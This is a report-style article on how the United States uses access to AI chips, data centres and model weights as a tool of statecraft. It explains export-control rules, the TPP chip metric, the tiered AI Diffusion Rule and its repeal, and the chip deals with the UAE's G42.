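# Access to Frontier AI Models and Computing Power as an Instrument of Statecraft

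## How chips and models became something governments can grant or withhold

Access to artificial intelligence is an instrument of statecraft when a government grants or denies another country advanced AI chips, data centres or AI models to win something from it. The United States does this more than any other state, because American companies design most of the chips and build most of the strongest models. What it seeks in return varies. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), the American aims in the Gulf deals of 2024 and 2025 were to keep Chinese suppliers out of the region's digital infrastructure, sell chips and cloud services, and draw Gulf money into AI development led by American firms.

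Until 2022, a Chinese company could order the best AI chips much as it ordered any other computer part. The US government was able to change that because very few companies supply the chips, and American law applies to those companies even when their factories are overseas.

### A handful of suppliers

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comes from large numbers of specialised processors working together in data centres. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of these AI chips for weeks or months. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. TSMC also makes AI chips for AMD and Google. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models from 2023, has 80 billion transistors and is made with TSMC's 4N process, according to *H100*, a hardware guide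 from the German university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud.

TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and American firms also lead in chip design software. A country that loses access to any of these suppliers has no equivalent available and must spend years building its own.

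### American law in foreign factories

The United States can block some chip shipments that never enter its territory, such as those from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre. It does so under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, administers the rule.

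The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the rule for AI chips, which has a product test and a destination test. A foreign-made chip powerful enough to appear on the control list meets the product test if it is the "direct product" of listed American technology or software. It also meets the test if it comes from a plant where a major component, such as an essential machine, is the product of such technology. This second condition covers TSMC's chips, since no advanced chip factory runs without American equipment. The destination test covers "any location worldwide".

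BIS developed this reach to target a single company, the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts how BIS applied the same approach to Russia and Belarus in February 2022, and to Chinese organisations in advanced computing later that year. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the scope worldwide for AI chips and sorted countries into tiers. BIS formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope. Morrison Foerster's law firm note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats keeping that scope as a major development in its own right.

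In December 2024 BIS added two more direct product rules with the stated goal of impairing China's production of advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. One of them covers listed chipmaking machines bound for China if they contain a chip from a plant that uses American technology, as nearly all modern machines do. BIS exempted shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments run their own controls. Washington has therefore relied on persuasion at least as much as on law to restrict lithography machines. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence that ASML needed to send its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

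### Licences, country groups and deemed exports

A chip under American jurisdiction needs an export licence only where a further provision requires one, which depends on the chip, the destination and the user. A licence is government permission for a particular export, and BIS can attach conditions to it, such as who may use or inspect the chips. BIS also publishes the presumption it applies to each class of application. Applications under a presumption of denial almost certainly fail, while those under a presumption of approval usually succeed, though the exporter still has to apply.

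A country's access to American chips depends largely on which country groups Washington places it in. Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under an American arms embargo, including China. Group A:5 holds close allies and A:6 some further partners. A country can belong to several groups, and under the 2023 chip rules, membership in A:5 or A:6 cancelled the effect of membership in D:1 or D:4. Washington can therefore change a country's access to chips by moving it between groups, without changing the chip rules, and it can offer such a move to other governments.

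American export controls also apply to a chip after delivery. Sending it on to another country is a re-export, and a change of user or use within a country is a transfer. Either may require permission. These rules give BIS legal grounds to act against diversion, the passing of chips to a buyer or country without authorisation, although BIS may not detect it.

Technology can also be exported without leaving the United States. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, anyone in the country who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation or a look at the right document is enough. The doctrine does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. BIS also excluded deemed exports from the licence requirement in its 2023 chip rule, so American chip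 companies did not need licences under that rule for their own foreign staff.

### What counts as a powerful chip

Regulators need a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one, and since 2023 the main number has been total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

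MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 accounts for manufacturers counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker or stronger just by choosing a different format. If formats give different results, the highest one counts.

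For the H100 in its most powerful form, the SXM version, Nvidia publishes a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's datasheet puts performance without sparsity at half, and BIS counts only the figure without it. The rate that matters is therefore 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia has already counted each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the factor of 2 is inside the figure, and only the bit length remains:

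1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The calculation for 16-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip processes numbers twice as long at half the speed. BIS set its principal threshold at 4,800 in 2023, and one H100 scores more than three times that. Forgetting to remove the sparsity bonus gives 31,664, twice the correct value.

### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 7 October, was the first broad attempt to hold back a country's AI by limiting its hardware. It restricted the sale to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, items for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment restrictions took effect on the day of release, and five days later BIS barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories without permission. BIS gave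 China's military modernisation and surveillance as its reasons. When companies complained that it had not consulted them enough, BIS answered that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

The 2022 limits applied to a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links but much the same arithmetic speed. A year later BIS acknowledged that unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones.

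The October 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange test and relied only on measures of processing performance. A data-centre chip fell under the strictest control if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each to reach 4,800. Under the rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 escaped the strictest control only if it was larger than about 270 square millimetres, which made a big cluster of such chips expensive to build. Somewhat weaker chips could still go to China if the exporter notified BIS in advance and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

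The most important change for diplomacy was that BIS extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. BIS would presume denial for China, the other embargoed countries, and their companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the newly covered countries. It would presume approval for everyone else on the lists, including the Gulf monarchies, which were then in D:4. BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, and it justified the extension by the risk of diversion to China. There is no need to doubt that reason, but the rule also meant that dozens of governments not under embargo now needed US approval for their AI plans. Because that approval was likely but not certain, the United States could use it effectively in bargaining.

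### What can be granted, and what can be taken back

Besides allowing chip exports, a government can grant access by approving a data centre in another country, letting foreign customers use chips over a network, or letting them use a finished model. The developer can offer the model through an interface while keeping it on its own machines, or hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These forms of access differ most in what the recipient keeps if the two countries fall out.

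| What a state grants | What the recipient keeps after a cut-off | What the granting side can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The chips, which go on working | Further chips, repairs and software updates |
| A data centre on the recipient's soil | The building and power supply, and the chips if it owns them | The services of any foreign operator |
| Remote access to compute | Whatever it has already computed and downloaded | All further use, almost at once |
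| A model through an interface | The answers it has already received | All further use, almost at once |
| Model weights | A complete working copy | Later versions only |

Washington's control over a data centre abroad depends heavily on who runs it. Chavez contrasts an arrangement in the United Arab Emirates, where the local firm G42 owns the building and Microsoft operates the cloud inside it, with a Saudi project in which the state-owned company Humain would run Nvidia's chips itself. Washington can order an American operator to stop serving a customer, but if the local company owns and runs everything, Washington can only threaten to refuse the next shipment of chips.

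Remote access was hard to fit into export law for years because no chip crosses the user's border. BIS asked for comments on the problem in 2023 and adopted a licence requirement in November 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on a significant scale must obtain a licence within 90 days or, in the rule's words as quoted by Morrison Foerster, "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the government leverage over chips it has already allowed out of the country, but only if their owner expects to buy more, as most do because chips age quickly in this industry.

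Model weights do not give governments this kind of control, because anyone with a copy can run, alter and copy them without the developer, and the US government cannot later withdraw that access. The Diffusion Rule would have created the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) first licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models (those whose weights are not published). BIS removed the entry for these weights from the control list in November 2026, along with most of the rest of the rule.

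### Denial and bargaining

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the standard theory of this kind of power. It starts from the observation that global networks tend to grow hubs, a few points through which most of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what flows through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

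In this argument, a state's institutions affect whether it can cut others off or only watch them. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging. Over the internet, the United States could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for excluding other countries. For chips, it has those institutions in BIS and the direct product rule. It also has some of the panopticon, since BIS learns from every licence application who wants how many chips and where. The legal machinery for models is much less developed.

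Liberal scholars of interdependence doubt that such advantages last. Farrell and Newman cite Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided as others filled the gaps. Companies similarly warned BIS after 2022 that burdensome controls would lead foreign manufacturers to design American content out of their products. This shift is slow in chips because the machines are so hard to replace, but every use of the chokepoint gives others more reason to try to replace them.

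Governments sometimes restrict chips to deny them to a rival and sometimes to bargain with them. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position to gain "a bargaining advantage", which covers only the second aim. When the aim is denial, as with the presumption of denial for China in 2022 and 2023, no concession would change the policy, and its success depends on how much compute the rival ends up with. When the aim is to bargain, the other side has to believe that it will go without the chips if it refuses and get them if it agrees, because a government that expects to go without them either way has no reason to concede anything.

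Denial and bargaining conflict. Officials who have called a chip too dangerous for a rival to own weaken their own case when they offer it in a trade negotiation, and allies who gave up sales to support denial will notice. Bargaining also requires consistency, which American policy has lacked. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and took another eighteen months to remove it.

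The more easily Washington can revoke access, the stronger its threat to do so, but the less buyers can rely on its promise of continued supply. A careful buyer will therefore press for model weights or for chips that it owns and runs itself, and once Washington has provided those, it has much less leverage.

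## The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025–2026: access by country tier

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left the presidency, BIS extended its licence requirement for AI chips from a few dozen countries to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers by how much the US government trusted them. It capped the computing power available to the middle tier, though governments and companies that accepted American security terms could get more. The rule also brought the weights of the strongest AI models under export control for the first time. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

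### Three tiers of countries

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Ten were members of the European Union: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies in the top tier could keep buying AI chips without a licence if they first certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent them to outsiders for training frontier models. BIS said it chose these countries because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

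At the bottom were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, including China. Nothing changed for them, and BIS went on presuming denial.

Every other country fell in the middle tier, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts at about 120 countries. They included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, the Gulf monarchies and the other 17 members of the European Union. A company's treatment depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a data centre in Frankfurt could not use the allies' exception if its parent company was in Mumbai.

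### How a middle-tier country could obtain chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security set all its limits in total processing performance (TPP), summed over every chip in an order or a country. Dividing the limits by 15,832, the TPP of one H100, almost always gives close to a round number, so the drafters evidently counted in H100s and then converted to TPP.

A company could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips also had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor.

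Anything larger needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country as a whole had reached 790,000,000 TPP, a single allowance for the three years from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Once a country had used up its allowance, BIS would refuse further licence applications. All the companies in a country shared one allowance. They could not reserve part of it in advance, because each application needed a firm purchase order and the licence normally lapsed after one year instead of the usual four. BIS would at most double the allowance for a country whose government assured Washington that it would protect the chips. The rule's list of such governments was empty when the rule was published.

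Only "validated end users" could receive the largest quantities. BIS approves these companies in advance so that exporters can ship to them without separate licences. BIS had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule divided it in two.

Universal status was only for companies based in the top tier. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country elsewhere. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. National status covered one country at a time and was also open to companies from the middle tier. Each approved company received its own allowance, which rose every quarter from 633,000,000 TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP (about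 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set these allowances to stay roughly 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the best models to require.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips shipped to validated companies did not count against the national cap. The rule also did not limit how many companies in one country could qualify.

### The security terms

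Companies had to accept demanding security conditions to get validated status. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes them in full in its copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. Controlled model weights had to be stored on machines that held no other organisation's data. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a few well-defined functions.

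Many of the terms concerned China. An applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in D:5 countries, disclose any joint ventures with those companies, and have no ties to those countries' armed forces or intelligence services. Applicants for national status normally had to name their customers. They also had to explain how they would check that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS could audit the sites and withdraw the status.

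Nearly all of these conditions concerned security. The guidelines forbade uses that enabled repression or human rights abuses, but did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

Validated companies needed permission from BIS to train a model above the rule's threshold for controlled weights outside the top tier, or to train one for a customer based outside it. A middle-tier country could therefore acquire a very large data centre and still not have the right to train a closed frontier model in it.

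### Building a cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose that a middle-tier government wanted a single cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2026.

Small orders would have been an impractical way to assemble the 100,000-chip cluster. A company could import about 1,700 chips this way in 2025 and the same number in 2026, so 30 unrelated companies would have had to place full orders in both years and pool their chips. Ordinary licences would have supplied half the cluster, provided nobody else in the country bought chips. Government assurances to Washington would have raised the maximum to about 99,800, still 200 short.

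The government could instead have invited an American cloud company with universal status. Because of the 7 per cent limit, the company would have needed a worldwide fleet equivalent to 1.43 million H100s before it could put 100,000 of them in this country. The company would have owned the chips and decided where to send the next ones.

A local company with national status could have completed the cluster in the first quarter of 2026, when its allowance reached about 119,900 H100s. However, the guidelines made a middle-tier company eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could withdraw the status if either government ended that arrangement. Another passage in the rule said only that Washington "may" seek such assurances. On the stricter reading, a local company could in practice own a cluster of this size only if its government had an agreement with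 Washington.

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26,900,000 TPP per company per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790,000,000 TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
| Licences with government assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user | 4,272,750,000 TPP per company by the end of 2026 | 269,900 |
| Universal validated end user | 7 per cent of the company's computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

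### The control on model weights

The new entry for model weights, 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. BIS chose training compute as the test because it tracks a model's ability fairly well and developers set it before training begins, though BIS acknowledged that a better measure might emerge.

The entry includes a method for counting. For a simple network with N weights, processing one piece of training data takes about 2N operations, and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes:

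operations = 6 × N × D

A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text. Because developers might train one model on the output of another, BIS also counted the operations used to train the earlier model if more than a tenth of the new model's training used unpublished data from that single closed model.

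The rule did not control open-weight models. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained above the threshold. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the most efficient published methods, the threshold for closed models would rise to that figure.

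BIS would presume denial of licenses to send controlled weights to any company based outside the top tier. It reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist group or a rival state permanent use of a model. Companies based in the top tier could store weights in most of the world if the site met the main security standards. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips under American jurisdiction.

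This last provision mattered because a country could have reached the threshold without exceeding the national cap. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 49,900 H100s would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 59 days. The ban on frontier training applied only to validated companies, so a buyer with ordinary licences could have trained such a model unless its licence forbade it. But the developer could not have sent the weights abroad, or given them to another company at home, without permission that BIS would presumably have refused.

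BIS placed no new limits on using a model through an interface, which it described as the safe way to share frontier AI with the world. In June 2026 the government also restricted the use of two Anthropic models through an interface.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

Any export of chips or weights, even to an ally, creates some risk of theft or diversion. But much of AI's economic benefit depends on foreign companies having the technology, and American developers need data centres abroad to serve foreign customers. To balance these concerns, BIS proposed to keep the largest training clusters in trusted countries and let everyone else follow about a year behind, which would give governments time to understand each generation of models before it spread. The gap between the basic cap and the larger allowances would also give middle-tier countries a reason to tighten their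 security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

The chip industry disputed that the rule affected only the frontier. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, objected that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and imposed quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of their use (SIA, 2025). That fairly describes the licence requirement, since an H100 used to answer a bank's customers needed the same permission as one used to train a frontier model. BIS could reply that most buyers need far fewer than 1,700 such chips a year, but that does not help the many small buyers who go through distributors.

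Ned Finkle, who ran Nvidia's government affairs, called the rule misguided and warned that it would weaken American leadership. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, expected it to give Chinese suppliers most of the world's chip market. His prediction is plausible over ten years but less convincing for the three years the caps covered, when American controls on chipmaking machines were holding back Chinese production. The caps never took effect, so nobody can say how many buyers they would have driven away.

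The European Union objected on the day BIS released the rule. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The tiers divided a single market in which goods move freely, placing Germany in the top tier and Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, below it. Poland's government protested too. A German company with universal status would have been free to build data centres in Warsaw, within the 7 per cent limit, which would have given Polish users some help but would not have helped a Polish company that wanted its own chips. BIS never published an assessment of any country against its two criteria, so a government left out of the top tier could not tell what it needed to fix.

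ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's note to clients, singles out the use of the same cap for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and predicts a "compliance nightmare". The validated end user programme partly addresses this criticism. Three Indian companies with national status could together have held about 960,000 H100s by 2027, far more than the Solomon Islands would want. But each company would first have had to meet the security terms, and India's government would have had to reach an arrangement with Washington.

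Other critics objected to the dependence itself. Fatih Oktay argued in *The Diplomat* that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to countries' willingness to side with the United States against China. The rule's text largely supports this, since a company could not obtain validated status while it relied on advanced Chinese chips. The drafters would hardly have denied it, because they regarded Chinese equipment in a data centre as a way for American technology to leak and had designed the larger allowances to change what other countries bought.

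### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS announced its decision two days before companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the new requirements and promised to formally repeal and replace the rule. Until it was repealed, the rule remained in the published regulations, and exporters could not be sure which provisions still applied.

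Some asked whether an older control had lapsed along with the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS was still enforcing its 2023 licence requirement for companies based in China and other embargoed countries, wherever they operated.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the repeal on 19 November 2026 and stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That is true of the caps and the worldwide licence requirement, but some of the permissions did become available. BIS let companies use certain exceptions from the first day, and a notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, shows that the American export filing system had a code for small orders under the rule.

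The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the entry for model weights and several of the exceptions. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for chips and, as Morrison Foerster notes, an exception for manufacturers. This exception lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive AI chips to develop, produce or store them, which protects supply chains that cross several borders. The repeal document also introduced licence requirements for five countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

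### What the rule changed in negotiations

For four months in early 2025, middle-tier governments knew how many American chips they could get without a deal. From 15 May, each would be allowed small orders and, under a national cap, about 49,900 H100s over three years. Publishing such terms ought to strengthen the side that sets them, because any larger offer then looks like a concession. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on the day the president began a tour of the Gulf. During that tour, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership under which, Chavez reports, up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might go to the Emirates each year. That is ten times as many chips each year as the cap would have allowed over three years, and each Blackwell chip is more powerful than an H100. The prospect of the cap may have made the Emirates readier to accept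 American conditions, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The episode showed other governments that a country with money to invest could do far better by negotiating than by relying on the published terms.

Later deals have conditions similar to the rule's. Chavez thinks the Biden administration's controls, including this rule, significantly shaped the setting in which the Gulf partnerships emerged. The licence terms that Chavez expected for Emirati and Saudi chips include bans on Chinese technology and personnel, detailed logs, audits and American inspections, all of which have close counterparts in the guidelines for validated end users. Such terms probably predate the rule, since Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 agreed in April 2024 to exclude Chinese customers, nine months before BIS issued it. The drafters seem to have collected terms already in use and offered them to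 everyone at once.

Whether to offer every country the same terms is still in dispute. Chavez argues for a general framework, and the Gulf deals of 2024 and 2025 support the argument. Of the four deals Chavez examined, only Microsoft's deal with G42 had a binding assurance agreement. The other three involved far more chips and had no comparable safeguards on public record. Published rules also show governments what they must do to qualify, and make it harder for a buyer refused in one country to try again in a neighboring one.

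The main argument for separate deals is that countries differ too much for one formula, as the complaints about India and Poland showed. Deals also let Washington ask for things it could not require through export regulations, such as investment in the United States. But each buyer will press for the best terms any other has received, and the terms often stay secret.

The Diffusion Rule was meant to be the predictable alternative. BIS published its allowances three years ahead so that industry could plan, but the next administration abandoned them after four months. A foreign government that had reorganised its data centres to qualify would have gained nothing. This weakens any future American offer of standing terms, at least until Congress or both parties back it. The power to make threats survived better because BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over AI chips and can bring another country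 under licensing by adding its name to a list. The rule of November 2026 allows the Secretary of Commerce to do so after consulting one other senior official.

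## The United Arab Emirates: from licensed chips to allied status

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced AI chips sent to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July 2026 it moved the country into group A:5, alongside Germany and Japan, and let the Emirati government and the country's leading AI company buy the best American chips without a licence. Between those dates the UAE turned away from Chinese equipment, promised to invest heavily in the United States and supported it in a war against Iran.

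The UAE's leading AI company is G42, whose subsidiaries work on cloud computing, spacecraft and a national genomics project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs and controls the company, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. His dual role makes it hard to separate what Washington has granted G42 from what it has granted the state.

### Microsoft, G42 and the break with Huawei

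G42 built its early infrastructure with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), a report in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, describes G42's data centres as full of Chinese technology until about 2024. American officials worried that China would benefit from chips sold to the company. At one stage they considered adding it to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign organisations, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a highly critical report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee.

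To gain American technology, G42 promised to divest from Huawei. Bloomberg's Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that this promise cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. At about the same time, G42 told American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies.

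Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding assurance agreement on security, after consulting the US and Emirati governments. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, published by the online law and policy journal Just Security, notes that the US government was not formally a party to the deal but that senior officials publicly endorsed it. Washington could pressure both companies because neither could bring advanced chips into the Emirates without a US licence.

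This first exchange gave G42 money and a partner with long experience of American export rules. The United States got a commitment to remove Huawei from the most important AI company in the Gulf, nineteen months before the Commerce Department announced a chip licence for G42 itself. It is less certain how completely G42 broke with China. The Senate Democrats cite reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. They also cite reports that American intelligence agencies had caught G42 providing technology that China used to improve its missiles. Their report includes no response from the company.

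### The May 2025 framework and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was to have 5 gigawatts of power capacity, the usual measure of a data centre's size. Just Security estimated that it could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The largest cluster in the world at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips.

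*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) sets out the public terms. G42 would build the campus on a 10-square-mile site, and American companies would help operate it. The two governments would tighten checks on customers, and only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would have access to the computing power. The department pointed out that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the Emirates, close enough for data centres there to respond quickly.

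According to press reports, the United States would let the Emirates import the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth (100,000) going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. More generally, the UAE promised to match its domestic AI investment with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. Earlier in 2025, it had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States across all industries.

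Some of this money would probably have come without the framework. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists two earlier ventures of MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls. In September 2024 MGX joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a fund that could invest $100 billion in data centres and related infrastructure. In January 2025 it joined Stargate, an American project with planned spending of $500 billion. Emirati investors wanted a share of the American AI industry for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the promised investment the United States obtained by offering chips.

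The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models.

According to Just Security's 2025 analysis, nobody outside the negotiations over the framework knew who would own the chips, who could use them remotely, what security information the US government would receive, or how it could punish a violation. If G42 owned the whole cluster and only rented out the American share, the UAE might take over all the chips for its own project. An unnamed American official said the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the UAE.

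### The licence for 35,000 chips

The framework did not exempt anyone from licensing, and BIS was slow to approve shipments. It approved American companies first, allowing Microsoft and Oracle to use advanced chips in Emirati projects. Smith said in November 2025 that Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions". Some Trump administration officials still worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing. The Commerce Department also reportedly pressed the Emirates to fulfil its investment pledges before it would approve anything for G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

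On 19 November 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. The Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion.

The total processing performance (TPP) of the licence shows how it compares with the Diffusion Rule. Without sparsity, Nvidia rates each GB300 processor at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, the format in which it scores highest:

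15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000 TPP

The Diffusion Rule capped an entire middle-tier country at 790,000,000 TPP over three years. This licence gave one company about 2.7 times as much, equal to roughly 132,600 H100s. That somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage, because developers have mostly trained large models with longer numbers than this calculation assumes. On 8-bit numbers, each GB300 has a TPP of about 40,000, and the licence comes to 1.8 times the cap. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, so if the department was counting modules, all these totals double.

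However, the licence looks ordinary compared with the Diffusion Rule's allowance for a single validated company, which would have reached about 269,900 H100s by the end of 2026. The 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 had hoped for. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in January 2026 that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips. By that measure, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, a small part of the planned campus's capacity.

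The Commerce Department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements. Hawkins's sources said only that the wider agreements with the two countries included terms against passing technology to hostile states. According to The Star's *US opens advanced chip gateway to G42* (2025), the chips would operate under the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that G42 developed and the Commerce Department approved. Soliman supported the sale but wanted the department to publish its requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators could invest with more confidence and every trusted partner would work to the same standards.

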